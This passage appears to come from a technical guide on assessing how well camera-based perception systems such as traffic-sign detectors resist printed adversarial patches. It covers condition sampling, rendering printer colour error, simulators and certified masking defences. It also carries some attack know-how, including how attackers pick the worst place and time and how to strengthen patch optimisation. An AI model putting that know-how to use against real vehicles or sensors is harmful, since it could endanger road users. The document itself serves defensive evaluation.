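Logs describe where the fleet has driven, which may not be where it will drive next year. They contain few examples of rare weather and usually no record of how glossy a surface was. If the developer finds the signs in the logs by searching for the system's own detections, the sample leaves out the signs the system missed, probably including those in the most difficult conditions. Taking the list of signs from a map avoids this.

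**The attacker's choice of place and time.** Fleet averages assume, in effect, that somebody puts patches on signs at random. Suppose that 10% of the approaches to a sign take place in the hour before sunset, when a patch succeeds 15% of the time, and that it succeeds in 0.5% of the other approaches. The average is 1.95%, just inside the 2% limit in the stop-sign claim. An attacker who puts the patch up for that hour and then removes it succeeds 15% of the time. With $S(d,t)$ as before, $a$ for a place and time, and $\mathcal{A}$ for all those open to the attacker, the relevant figure for patch $d$ is

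$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[S(d,t) \mid a\big]$$

This may be too pessimistic if the attacker cannot find the worst place. But under the stop-sign claim, the attacker has full access to the model and could run it on their own photographs of many junctions. For a patch left up for weeks, the worst case should be the worst place, averaged over all hours of use.

The most defensible annex would combine several sources, because no single one is enough. It would take its outer limits from the operational design domain, use logs for the natural and system factors, and assume the worst case within stated limits for place, time and materials. Ranges from attack code are best used only for making the patches.

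### Why factors have to be sampled together

Suppose the sun is low in 20% of approaches and shadows are long in 20%. Under a clear sky these are the same 20%, because a 3-metre post casts a shadow about 17 metres long when the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, and one of less than 2 metres when it is at 60 degrees. If a program draws the two factors independently for 5,000 simulated approaches, it produces on average:

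| | Real frequency | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun, long shadows | 1,000 | 200 |
| High sun, short shadows | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| Low sun, short shadows | 0 | 800 |
| High sun, long shadows | 0 | 800 |

Almost a third of the cases are impossible, and low sun with long shadows, which drivers meet every evening, appears only a fifth as often as it should. Deleting the impossible cases still leaves a low sun in only 5.9% of the remaining 3,400, compared with the true figure of 20%. A simulator that computes shadows from the sun's position avoids this mistake, but it may still let the user set the weather separately.

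Vassilev and colleagues' first set of simulations combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, which makes 972 scenarios. In 108 of them, a ninth of the total, the heaviest rain falls from a cloudless sky. One of these, a rainy night, is among their case studies. Rain with little cloud overhead does occur, but in less than a ninth of all driving.

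Rain also lengthens the car's stopping distance, from 26 metres on dry asphalt to 51 metres on wet asphalt, so the car has to recognise the sign from almost twice as far away. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance in every scenario. That makes it easier to compare what the cameras could see, but anyone estimating how often the car would fail to stop should vary the required distance with the rain.

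Even if no combination is impossible, the links between factors can change the success rate. When a car passes a sign 3 metres to the side of its path, the viewing angle is about 6 degrees from 30 metres away and 45 degrees from 3 metres away. The closest views are therefore the most oblique. Yuan and Zhang's success rates for printed patches, including the two close-range rates given earlier, show how much such a link can matter:

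| | Within 15° of straight on | Beyond 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 66.89% |

When half the views come from each distance and half from each angle, the average success rate depends on how the distances and angles are paired. It is 30% if all the close views are oblique and all the farther ones are straight on, 65% with the opposite pairing, and 48% if distance and angle are sampled independently. These percentages are only an illustration, because the photographs cover seven different objects, which may explain part of the odd pattern at the wider angle.

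The simplest way to preserve the relationships between conditions is to sample complete records from logs, so that the place, date, weather and speed of one real approach stay together. Where the logs contain too few records, a program can sample the causes first and then compute their effects. It can compute the sun's position from the place, date and time, the light level from the sun's position and cloud cover, and the exposure time, which affects motion blur, from the light level.

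Recording every dependency in a probability table quickly becomes unmanageable. If each factor has five levels, the table for one factor that depends on four others has 625 rows. Wiesbrock instead specifies how often each level of each factor occurs overall and describes the dependencies with functions. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that fits both. This is much easier to maintain, but somebody still has to justify the functions.

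### Even coverage or operational frequency

An evenly spaced grid is good for finding conditions in which a system fails. Vassilev and colleagues used one to identify fog and a low sun as the weather factors with the greatest effect on recognition. But a third of their scenarios have the sun below the horizon and a third have the densest fog on the grid, so the share of scenarios in which the car fails does not estimate how often it would fail on the road.

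A sample that follows operational frequency does estimate that rate, and the stop-sign claim requires this kind of sample. However, it can easily miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one approach out of 1,000, a random sample of 200 real approaches has an 82% chance of not including it. Missing the condition barely affects the average rate, but the omission is acceptable only if the attacker cannot choose when the condition occurs.

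Developers can get an operational rate from a grid by weighting the results, which is also how Wiesbrock's two testers could both have arrived at 90.7%. If $\pi_c$ is the share of real approaches that fall in cell $c$ of the grid, and $p_c$ is the patch's success rate there, then

$$p = \sum_c \pi_c\, p_c$$

The weighted sum of these results gives the average rate, and the largest $p_c$ shows where an attacker who could choose the conditions would do best. Both claims need enough tests in each cell, and each cell must be narrow enough for one rate to describe it. Bagley and colleagues found that patches sometimes became much more effective at particular distances, in sharp spikes that a coarse grid could miss. A patch that never succeeds in the tests may therefore still work under conditions between the tested points.

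Full grids also grow too fast to include every factor. Ten factors with five levels each make almost 10 million combinations. In their main test, Yuan and Zhang varied nine aspects of the camera's position and optics one at a time, which took 2,457 images per scene. A full grid with the same 91 values per aspect would need more than $10^{17}$ images. Varying one factor at a time shows how quickly an attack weakens as the camera moves away from the original view, but it doesn't support an operational rate or a claim about the worst combination.

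### What to record

An assessor should be able to draw the sample again without asking the developer for help. The record therefore needs:

- each factor with its unit and method of measurement, including factors that the test held constant or ignored
- the source of each frequency, with the dates and places of any logs and the rules for excluding data
- the dependencies between factors, preferably as the code that draws the cases
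- the places, times and materials open to the attacker, and which factors the developer averaged over
- the software version, the random seed, and a file with the values and weight of every case
- any cases that the developer discarded, and why

Published papers vary in how fully they report the physical conditions they used. Yuan and Zhang list nearly all the ranges they used for optimisation, and name lighting, shadows, weather, motion blur and surface reflectance among the factors they left out. Yan and colleagues define their brightness and noise ranges with symbols but give no values, so another team could not reproduce those settings.

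Records of tests with printed patches should include the measured values as well as the planned ones, since a session planned for "full sun" may take place under thin cloud. Some values can be recovered later, as when Shrestha and colleagues worked out the camera's height from the known size of an object in the photographs.

An assessor can rerun the code with the original seed to confirm it produces the same cases, then with a new seed to see whether the result holds. They should also compare how often conditions occur together, such as rain with a low sun, against logs from a period the developer did not use. Checking each factor separately would not reveal whether the developer had sampled them independently.

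## Simulating printing, lighting and viewpoint

A record of the conditions for 5,000 approaches contains only numbers, such as distances, sun heights and exposure times. To get a success rate from it, a developer has to render each row as an image of the patch that the model can process. Rendering adds further assumptions, some of which can change the success rate by tens of percentage points.

### From a design file to a camera image

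Suppose a developer has a photograph of an ordinary stop sign and wants to know what the camera would have recorded with a 30 cm patch on it. A program can work this out in six steps:

1. Replace each colour in the design file with the colour that the printer would actually produce.
2. Choose where on the sign the patch goes, in centimetres.
3. Warp the patch to match the angle and distance of the sign.
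4. Adjust its brightness and contrast to match the light on the sign.
5. Blur it and add sensor noise to match the rest of the photograph.
6. Paste it into the photograph.

For a flat patch and an ideal lens, the warp is a homography. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use one to lay a patch on the table in front of a robot arm. A point $(u, v)$ in the design lands on the image pixel $(x, y)$, where

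$$x = \frac{h_{11}u + h_{12}v + h_{13}}{h_{31}u + h_{32}v + h_{33}}, \qquad y = \frac{h_{21}u + h_{22}v + h_{23}}{h_{31}u + h_{32}v + h_{33}}$$

Multiplying all nine values of $h$ by the same nonzero number doesn't change the warp, so there are only eight unknowns, and the positions of the patch's four corners determine them. The denominator grows with distance from the camera, so the far side of a patch looks smaller. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1 across the patch, the far edge is 25% farther away than the near edge, and the position in pixels is $x = 45u/(1 + 0.25u)$. The patch is then 36 pixels wide, with 20 pixels for the near half and 16 for the far half. A simpler affine warp, which keeps parallel lines parallel, would make each half 18 pixels wide.

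Real lenses also bend straight lines. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in the training images for a small test vehicle. They calibrated the vehicle's camera, removed the lens distortion from background photographs, pasted in the signs, and reapplied the distortion. Simulating a patch on a curved surface also requires a 3D model of that surface.

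The simplest relighting formula multiplies the patch by a contrast and adds a brightness:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here $P$ is a colour value in the patch, between 0 and 1. With a contrast $\alpha$ of 0.40 and a brightness $\beta$ of 0.15, white becomes 0.55 and black becomes 0.15, which is plausible for a sign in shade. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every pixel and colour channel, the formula cannot produce a shadow across half the patch, the orange light of a sunset or a highlight on glossy paper.

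Simulated blur and noise should go on the patch alone if the background is a real photograph, because the photograph already has its own. If the whole scene is synthetic, they should go on the whole image. Shrestha and colleagues filtered out detail in their roof decal that was too fine for the drone's camera to record, so the optimiser could not rely on it.

The last step combines the photograph $x$ with the finished patch:

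$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot P'$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the patch covers the scene and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Huang and colleagues use only these two values, while Shrestha and colleagues allow fractions along the edge, as a real camera would record. The difference matters most for distant patches. On a 15×15-pixel patch, a quarter of the pixels lie on the border.

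Attackers who optimise a patch through this chain usually need every step to be differentiable, so that a program can calculate how changing each colour would affect the model's output. An assessor testing a finished design doesn't need differentiable steps, so they can use a slower, more accurate renderer than the one that produced the patch.

### What the printer does to the colours

The usual way to keep a patch to printable colours is the non-printability score, which *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, credits to Sharif and colleagues and gives as

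$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{c \in P} \min_{k \in K} \lVert c - k \rVert^2$$

where $c$ runs over the colours of the patch's pixels and $K$ is a list of printable colours. Each pixel adds the squared distance to the nearest colour on the list. Attackers include the score as a penalty in the optimisation. Researchers were still doing so in 2025, for instance in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025).

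The score's usefulness depends on how well the list matches the colours the printer can produce. Shrestha and colleagues complain that researchers typically use a generic list instead of measuring their own printer. *DOEPatch* (2023) is an exception, and took its colours from phone photographs of its printer's output. Because the score is a penalty and not a hard limit, an optimiser can keep some unprintable colours if they help the attack enough. Even a low score doesn't indicate which colour will come out when the file specifies a particular red.

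On Shrestha and colleagues' chart of 216 colours, the median difference between the requested and the printed colour was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is the smallest that people can see. For one colour in twenty, the difference was 24.9 or more. Average chroma, a measure of how vivid colours are, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34% of pixels differed on average between digital patches and their printed versions. That figure is much less informative because it doesn't show whether the differences are large enough to matter.

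The chart covers one printer and one material, and it was captured with a scanner rather than a vehicle's camera. Huang and colleagues instead use a small neural network to model how colours change between the digital patch and the physical scene. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) groups such learned models under "neural rendering" and lists them as an alternative to colour constraints and EOT. Learned models can capture the printer and camera together, but an assessor has to check whether the network still works in lighting absent from its training data.

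If ignoring the printer always made attacks look stronger than they are, the simulated rate would err on the safe side. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether it does. They optimised two decals with the same 17 settings, changing only the available colours. One decal could use an evenly spaced set of digital colours, and the other only colours measured from the printed chart. They repeated each optimisation three times and tested the results on simulated aerial images under 13 "victim conditions". These covered 11 models, one of which (CLIPSeg) takes a text prompt describing what to find and was tested with three prompts.

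The table gives the average attack success rate for the conditions in which all three runs with one colour set clearly beat all three runs with the other.

| Model | Task | Digital colours | Printer's colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | segmentation | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | segmentation | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| SegFormer-B2 | segmentation | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | segmentation from text | 55.3% | 43.4% |
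| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | segmentation from text | 53.6% | 41.4% |
| FCOS | detection | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n | detection | 6.2% | 4.4% |

After a single run, the printer's colours appeared ahead on all six ordinary segmentation models. Repeat runs confirmed this for only three, so a developer who optimises one patch per setting could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the printer's duller colours had helped by steering the optimiser away from detail that the camera would lose. They tested this by optimising 11 more decals, and the results did not support it. More vivid palettes worked about as well as the printer's on SegFormer-B0, and the success rate showed no trend with the number of inks. But three random palettes with the same number of inks, the same lightness and nearly the same vividness had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The particular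 hues seem to matter, but nobody has explained why. The evidence is thin because each palette had only one optimisation run and the comparison used one model.

A test with idealised colours is therefore not automatically conservative for a safety case. Attackers choose their own printers, so the developer should measure the colours that several good printers produce and optimise patches for each printer.

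### Overlays on real photographs

The simplest simulation is a flat overlay, which pastes the patch into a photograph after a few random adjustments. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tilts the patch by up to 5 degrees about two axes, rotates it by up to 10 degrees in the image plane, multiplies its brightness by 0.4 to 1.6 and shifts it slightly. It draws these values independently of the photograph, so a bright patch facing the camera may be pasted onto a dark sign that faces away.

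*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) fitted the adjustments to each photograph instead. Its benchmark contains 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world, and each sign has its own warp and relighting values. To find the warp, a program traced the sign's outline, fitted a polygon or an ellipse to it and picked four reference points. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they got an affine warp. The researchers checked the results by eye and corrected errors.

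To simulate lighting, Hingun and colleagues set $\beta$ to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and $\alpha$ to the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55, then $\beta = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.40$, as in the shaded-sign example above.

The photographs do not show a sign's true size, so Hingun and colleagues assumed one standard size for each type of sign. However, stop signs can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide depending on the road. A 10-inch patch spans 42% of the width of the smallest and 21% of the largest, so a wrong assumption makes the simulated patch too big or too small.

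To check the realism of the overlays, the researchers photographed 11 real signs in four scenes each, with and without a printed patch, for a total of 44 pairs. They then added the patch digitally to the photographs without one and compared the results with the photographs of the printed patch. The perspective warp had an average corner error of 1.13 (presumably in pixels), against 1.35 for an affine warp and 1.72 for shifting and scaling alone. The relighting error was 0.110 (about 28 brightness levels out of 255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1), and more complicated relighting methods did no better.

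This check is useful but limited. The researchers chose the best methods and settings on the same 44 pairs they used to report the errors, so the reported errors are probably slightly too low. More importantly, they measured only how closely the images matched and did not check whether the detector failed on the same ones. A success rate depends on this second property, which Yuan and Zhang call "attack-behavior fidelity". Small colour errors that a person would hardly notice can change a model's output.

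### What REAP found and how it has held up

Hingun and colleagues compared their benchmark with a common older method, in which a program pastes a clean drawing of a sign at a random place on a background photograph and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. They used REAP-S, a version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. The table gives attack success rates for three detectors without special defences.

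| Patch | Detector | Synthetic signs | REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 10 by 10 inches | Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| | YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| | DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Two, 10 by 20 inches each | Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| | YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| | DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The synthetic test gave a higher rate in every case. It also failed to predict which types of sign were easiest to attack, so a developer could not correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount. Rendering error is not the only cause of the gap, because Hingun and colleagues optimised separate patches for each benchmark and the synthetic signs lacked the dirt, damage and variety of real ones.

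The benchmark published in 2022 is now called REAP-S, and a 2023 revision gave the name REAP to a new version with 100 sign classes. In the revised paper's conclusion, clearly visible patches fool an undefended model on less than 28% of signs, but this figure doesn't match the results in the table. An assessor should ask which version, patch size and detector a quoted "REAP result" refers to.

Lighting affected attack success more than geometry did. When Hingun and colleagues left out the relighting step, attack success rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, probably because a patch without relighting keeps the full contrast of the design file, even on a sign in deep shade. Replacing the perspective warp with a simpler one made much less difference.

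Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, also found lighting harder to simulate. They placed a printed patch in an indoor scene with a few household objects, changed one factor at a time, and tried to reproduce each change digitally. Rotating the patch had similar effects in both versions, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. Coloured light affected the two versions differently. Schack et al. trained a small neural network to find the digital colour adjustment that best matched a real coloured lamp. The detector's mean average precision, a score for how well it finds objects, was 0.40 under the real lamp but 0.14 in the best digital imitation, so the simulation made the patch look much more damaging than it was.

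Strong light produced a different error. With the camera's exposure fixed, the printed patch stopped working once the image was so bright that pixel values clipped at their maximum, because clipping turns different colours into the same white. The digital patch worked equally well at every brightness tested. These results come from one scene and an old detector, so the size of the errors may not carry over to a modern vehicle. But clipping happens in any camera, so a renderer should include it.

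On SegFormer-B0, the success rate of Shrestha and colleagues' decal fell from 28.9% when the drone was within 10 degrees of directly overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees. Across morning, midday and evening light, it varied only from 10.8% to 17.4%. These results seem to conflict with those of Hingun and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much success changes when the conditions change, while Hingun and colleagues measured how much the result changes when the renderer leaves out a step. The drone images also covered only clear weather and three times of day. Neither study's results justify simplifying the lighting.

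Yuan and Zhang raise a more basic limitation. Each photograph in REAP shows a sign from one position in one light, so it can't be used to find out how an attack would have performed from 5 metres closer or an hour later. Testing this requires a scene in which the camera and the sun can move.

### Game engines

Simulators such as AirSim and CARLA, an open-source program for testing automated driving, render the whole scene with video game technology. The developer can place the camera anywhere and knows the exact position of every object. Shrestha and colleagues used AirSim to render 12,562 drone images from positions around ten vehicles, at heights of 20 to 60 metres and angles of up to 70 degrees from vertical.

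This precision still needs checking. Shrestha and colleagues placed large markers in the scene and calculated where they should appear in the images. The predictions were far off because the simulator reported object and camera positions in coordinate systems offset by about 40 metres. Correcting for this cut the average error about a thousandfold, to less than one pixel. Without the test, every height and patch placement could have been wrong while the images looked normal.

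A game engine simulates only what its makers built into it. The drone images had no motion blur because the virtual camera did not move, and the simulated city had only ten suitable vehicles, three of which were available for testing. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA* that attack research based on CARLA differs from the real world in its scenes and lighting, and often ignores how the painted or printed surface reflects light. Hingun and colleagues note that building varied scenes by hand takes a lot of work. A detector trained on real photographs may also behave differently on computer graphics, even when no patch is present. A developer can check for this by comparing the detector's error rates on real and simulated images without patches.

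### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

Newer methods build the scene from photographs of a real place. The most common is 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, semi-transparent ellipsoids. A program adjusts their positions, shapes, opacities and colours until the rendered images match the photographs. It can then render the same place from new camera positions. Yuan and Zhang used this method to test fixed patches and compared the results with photographs of printed ones.

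Ordinary Gaussian splatting lets the colour of an ellipsoid depend on the viewing direction, which reproduces reflections well but mixes the lighting in the photographs into the surface colours. Lou and colleagues explain that the developer then can't change the lighting, and that an optimiser can create a texture that shows a different pattern from each direction. No printer can make such a texture, so its simulated success rate would not apply to any real attack. An assessor can detect this by asking for the single flat image that the developer would send to the printer and rerunning the test with it.

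Lou and colleagues' own version, which they use to design camouflage for whole vehicles, stores the surface's base colour, roughness, metallic quality and orientation separately from the light, so they can change the lighting without changing the paint. Separating light from material proved unreliable across an entire scene, so they use a generative model to relight the original background. The relit background is a plausible guess, which could matter if the detector relies on context. Their camouflage reduced detection more than earlier designs did in both simulated and physical tests, though part of the gain comes from a change to the optimiser. These results show that the method produces strong attacks, but they don't show that its simulated rates are accurate.

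Reconstructions are also unreliable where there were too few photographs. *CARLA-GS* (2026) combines CARLA's vehicle motion with Gaussian rendering, and reports that surfaces can tear when the camera moves to a viewpoint the original photographs did not cover. Nearby vehicles are especially prone to this, and the method replaces them with separately reconstructed 3D models. In a patch test, the torn or replaced surface may be the one carrying the patch. The developer should record how far each simulated viewpoint is from the nearest real photograph and exclude viewpoints that are too far away.

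| Method | Taken from reality | What the developer can vary | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat overlay | the photograph | tilt, brightness and position of the patch | the sign's own angle and light |
| Fitted overlay | the photograph, with the sign's angle and overall light | the patch design and its place on the sign | new viewpoints; partial shadow, coloured light and gloss |
| Game engine | little, unless modelled by hand | almost everything | real materials, clutter and camera faults, unless someone adds them |
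| Reconstructed scene | the place and its appearance | viewpoint; light only in relightable versions | views far from any photograph; usually moving objects |

The right method depends on the claim. For an average rate over normal driving, fitted overlays on photographs sampled from fleet logs are a good choice, because each photograph preserves a real combination of conditions. For a claim about an attacker who chooses the location, a developer can reconstruct a few of the most exposed junctions and move the camera along the paths vehicles take through them. A game engine is most useful for situations too rare or dangerous to photograph, as long as somebody has checked its rates against real images in more ordinary conditions.

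## Covering attacks that nobody has tried

A developer can use a renderer to score any patch design, but someone still has to supply the designs. Suppose a team optimises 40 patches and the best one succeeds in 1.5% of simulated approaches. The team has shown that an attacker can reach 1.5%, but a better search might find a patch that reaches 10%. If $p^*$ is the success rate of the best patch the attacker is allowed to use, a search gives a lower bound $L \le p^*$, but a safety case needs an upper bound $U \ge p^*$. Running more simulated approaches with the same 40 patches measures $L$ more precisely but doesn't bring it closer to $p^*$.

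Developers can search for attacks hard enough to argue that $L$ is close to $p^*$, or they can prove a value for $U$, which usually means building a special defence into the system.

### A model that only looked immune

Shrestha and colleagues used roof decals to attack two segmentation models, with full access to each. The models differ mainly in the network that extracts features from the image. The decal optimised on ConvNeXt-T succeeded against that model in 12.5% of cases, while the one optimised on Swin-T succeeded against Swin-T in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for an unoptimised decal. This low rate does not establish that Swin-T's design makes it nearly immune.

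The optimiser's log is evidence for a different explanation. Its loss, which should fall as the decal improves, rose by 8% over 3,000 steps. The likely cause is the objective, which was to lower the probability $q$ that the model assigned to "vehicle" at each pixel. The slope of $q$ with respect to the model's raw score is $q(1-q)$, which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. At a typical vehicle pixel outside the decal, Swin-T's $q$ was about 0.9997, so the slope was about 0.0003, compared with a maximum of 0.25, and the optimiser had almost no gradient to follow.

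Shrestha and colleagues switched to the log-odds of $q$, whose slope doesn't shrink, and changed how the program selected printable colours. The success rate rose to 5.9% on Swin-T and 16.2% on ConvNeXt-T. They made both changes together and ran each attack only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the original 0.5% was clearly due to a weak optimiser rather than a robust model.

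### What an adequate search includes

The repaired objective did not help on a third model, SegFormer-B0, where it gave 13.6%, against 14.7% for the original. Evaluators therefore need to try several objectives on each model.

The most effective attack algorithm can also differ between detectors. Hingun and colleagues tested detectors that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training data included patched images. They used two published attacks, RP2 and DPatch, with two optimisers, Adam and PGD. On Faster R-CNN, average success rates ranged from 1.8% to 5.1%, and DPatch with PGD had the highest. On YOLOF, that combination reached 12.7%, while RP2 with Adam reached 17.7%. A team that chose its attack on Faster R-CNN and reused it on YOLOF would have understated the success rate by 5 percentage points.

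An attack's results also depend on its random starting point. Three runs of the roof-decal attack on SegFormer-B0 that differed only in random seed gave rates from 12.7% to 17.2%. The highest rate is the one to report, because an attacker would keep the best patch.

The search should also allow every kind of attack that the claim covers. Shrestha and colleagues' printable decal had to resemble a plausible cargo marking, and it succeeded in 12.7% of all test cases on SegFormer-B0. A decal with no restrictions on its pixels succeeded in 26.5%. Some of its colours might not print accurately, but a search limited to plausible markings can't support a claim that covers any printed pattern.

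Some comparisons have a predictable result, so an unexpected result can expose a weak search. For example, an attacker with full access to a model can always use a patch made for another model. If that patch works better than the one found by searching on the target model, the search missed a stronger attack.

| Comparison | What a good search should find | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
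| Patch optimised on the target model, against one from other models | at least as successful | Swin-T: 0.5% against 3.0 to 4.2%; Faster R-CNN: 5.1% against 7.0% |
| Fewer restrictions on the design, against more | at least as successful | roof decals: after 400 steps, the middle of five levels of restriction did best |
| Larger patch, against a smaller one | usually at least as successful | DINO: missed 1.2% of signs with a 10 by 20 inch patch and 1.8% with a 10 by 10 inch patch |
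| Patch covering the whole sign | success near 100% | DINO: 66% |

The detectors in the table are the adversarially trained versions. The odd result for restrictions disappeared when Shrestha and colleagues ran the optimiser for 3,000 steps, which shows that 400 were too few. DINO's results are harder to interpret. It missed 9.4% of signs with no patch, so the patches seemed to help it. Hingun and colleagues suspect that DINO had overfitted to the kind of patch it saw in training, in which case its low miss rate may not extend to other kinds. The outline of a sign may be enough to reveal its type, which could also explain why DINO resisted a patch that covers the whole sign.

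A search can pass all these checks and still miss the best patch. The evaluator should therefore record the effort behind the result:

- every objective, optimiser and starting point, including the runs that failed
- the number of steps and the loss curve for each run
- the computing time and working hours, and the experience of the people involved
- what the team knew about the model and its defences

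With this record, an assessor can judge whether a plausible attacker would try harder, and another team can continue the search.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a vehicle runs a filter that finds and blurs regions with many sharp edges. Ordinary patches have many such edges, so the filter may stop nearly all of these patches. An adaptive attacker includes the filter in the optimisation loop and searches for a smooth pattern that gets past the filter. Shrestha and colleagues raise this possibility for their own decals, from which they had already removed fine detail, but they did not test the decals against any defence.

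Testing a defence only with patches made for the undefended model measures how well it works against attackers who don't know about it. The result can reasonably support a safety claim about the first weeks after release, but it is poor support for one about a vehicle's whole service life. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek et al., 2021) points out that newer attacks have repeatedly defeated defences supported only by experiments.

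### Fitting a patch to each image

Attackers do better when they can design a patch for one exact image. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much better on 24 overhead images, again using SegFormer-B0:

| Patch | Successes | Vehicle pixels lost outside the decal |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 10 of 24 (41.7%) | 3.0% |
| Universal, unrestricted pixels | 14 of 24 (58.3%) | 6.5% |
| Fitted to each image, printable | 24 of 24 | 26.2% |
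| Fitted to each image, unrestricted pixels | 24 of 24 | 47.0% |

The universal decals mostly affected the part of the vehicle they covered, because it is difficult to find a single pattern that works on every vehicle, from every height and in every position. Overfitting does not explain the result, since a universal decal with unrestricted pixels also mostly affected its own area, even on the images used to make it. The fitted patches, which Shrestha and colleagues call "an upper bound, not an attack", did not have to work across vehicles, heights and positions, and their optimisation did not include varying views or printing errors either.

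Hingun and colleagues made the same comparison on adversarially trained detectors. On Faster R-CNN, one patch per class of sign succeeded in 5.1% of cases, and patches fitted to each image succeeded in 16.0%. The rates were 17.7% and 28.2% on YOLOF, and 0.1% and 2.7% on DINO. Hingun and colleagues describe the per-image rate as an upper bound on any attacker's success.

That would be true if the search had found the best patch for each image. But the per-image attack ran for only 100 steps, compared with 1,000 for the per-class attack, and still took about a week on one graphics processor. The 16.0% is therefore a lower bound on what fitted patches can achieve, and it may not exceed the rate of the best shared patch. Hingun and colleagues say that existing attacks may be "far from optimal". The roof decals' 100% is a valid upper bound for those 24 images only because no rate can exceed 100%.

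Per-image rates still help in judging a claim. If patches fitted to individual images succeed much more often than universal patches, the system's apparent robustness depends heavily on the attacker not knowing the conditions in advance.

### Proving that no patch works

A certificate provides a real upper bound. For a clean image $x$, let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be every version of it that an attacker could create with a patch of the permitted size. The certificate proves that the defended model $F$ gives the correct output $O(x)$ for all of them:

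$$F(x') = O(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)$$

*Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) surveys 17 such defences. Some track the largest possible effect of a patch through every layer of the network, which doesn't scale to large images. Others classify many small regions of the image and take a vote. If a patch can touch at most 12 regions, it can reduce the winner's lead by at most 24 votes, so it can't change the result when the lead is 25. But small regions contain little information, and these models classify only about 50 to 70% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with over 80% for ordinary models.

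Masking defences avoid most of that loss by covering parts of the image before an ordinary model classifies it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied one called PatchCleanser to close-up images of German traffic signs. For images 128 pixels wide, they allowed the attacker one square patch of 20 by 20 pixels, anywhere in the image. The defence has 36 square masks, each 38 pixels wide and placed 19 pixels apart, so at least one mask completely covers any possible patch. It then works as follows:

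1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the 36 masked images.
2. If all 36 labels agree, output that label.
3. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label, add every mask in turn as a second one, and classify again.
4. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, output it. Otherwise, output the majority label.

To certify an image, the developer classifies the clean version under all 36 single masks and all 630 pairs of masks. The image is certified if all 666 labels are correct.

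If an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, the defence still outputs the correct label, whatever the patch looks like. To prove this, let $H$ be a mask that covers the patch. With $H$ in place, the model receives the same input as it would from the clean image, so its label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. If all 36 labels agree, they match the correct label from $H$. If they disagree, any mask with a wrong minority label fails step 4, because adding $H$ as the second mask restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, $H$ passes step 4, and the defence outputs the correct label. If the correct label is in the majority, no wrong label passes, and the defence outputs the majority label.

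Saxena and colleagues tested a small network and ResNet-50, a widely used larger one, on 2,000 images. They trained each network normally, then again on images covered by random pairs of masks. All figures below are for models with the defence switched on.

| Model and training | Correct, no patch | Correct, test patches | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
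| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

Normal training gave almost no certificates because a mask over the centre of a sign can hide the symbol. A 30 speed-limit sign then looks like a 50 or an 80, and the normally trained small network got no certificates for the 651 speed-limit signs.

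In the last row, the best possible attack breaks between 9% and 36% of the images that the defended ResNet-50 classified correctly without a patch. The lower bound comes from patches that Saxena and colleagues optimised against the undefended model and placed at random, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. The upper bound holds even for an attacker who sees the image before designing the patch, so it also covers fixed patches. It is valid but much too high to support a limit of 2% like the one in the stop-sign claim. Both figures also average over 43 kinds of sign, so a claim about stop signs would need the certified accuracy for stop signs alone.

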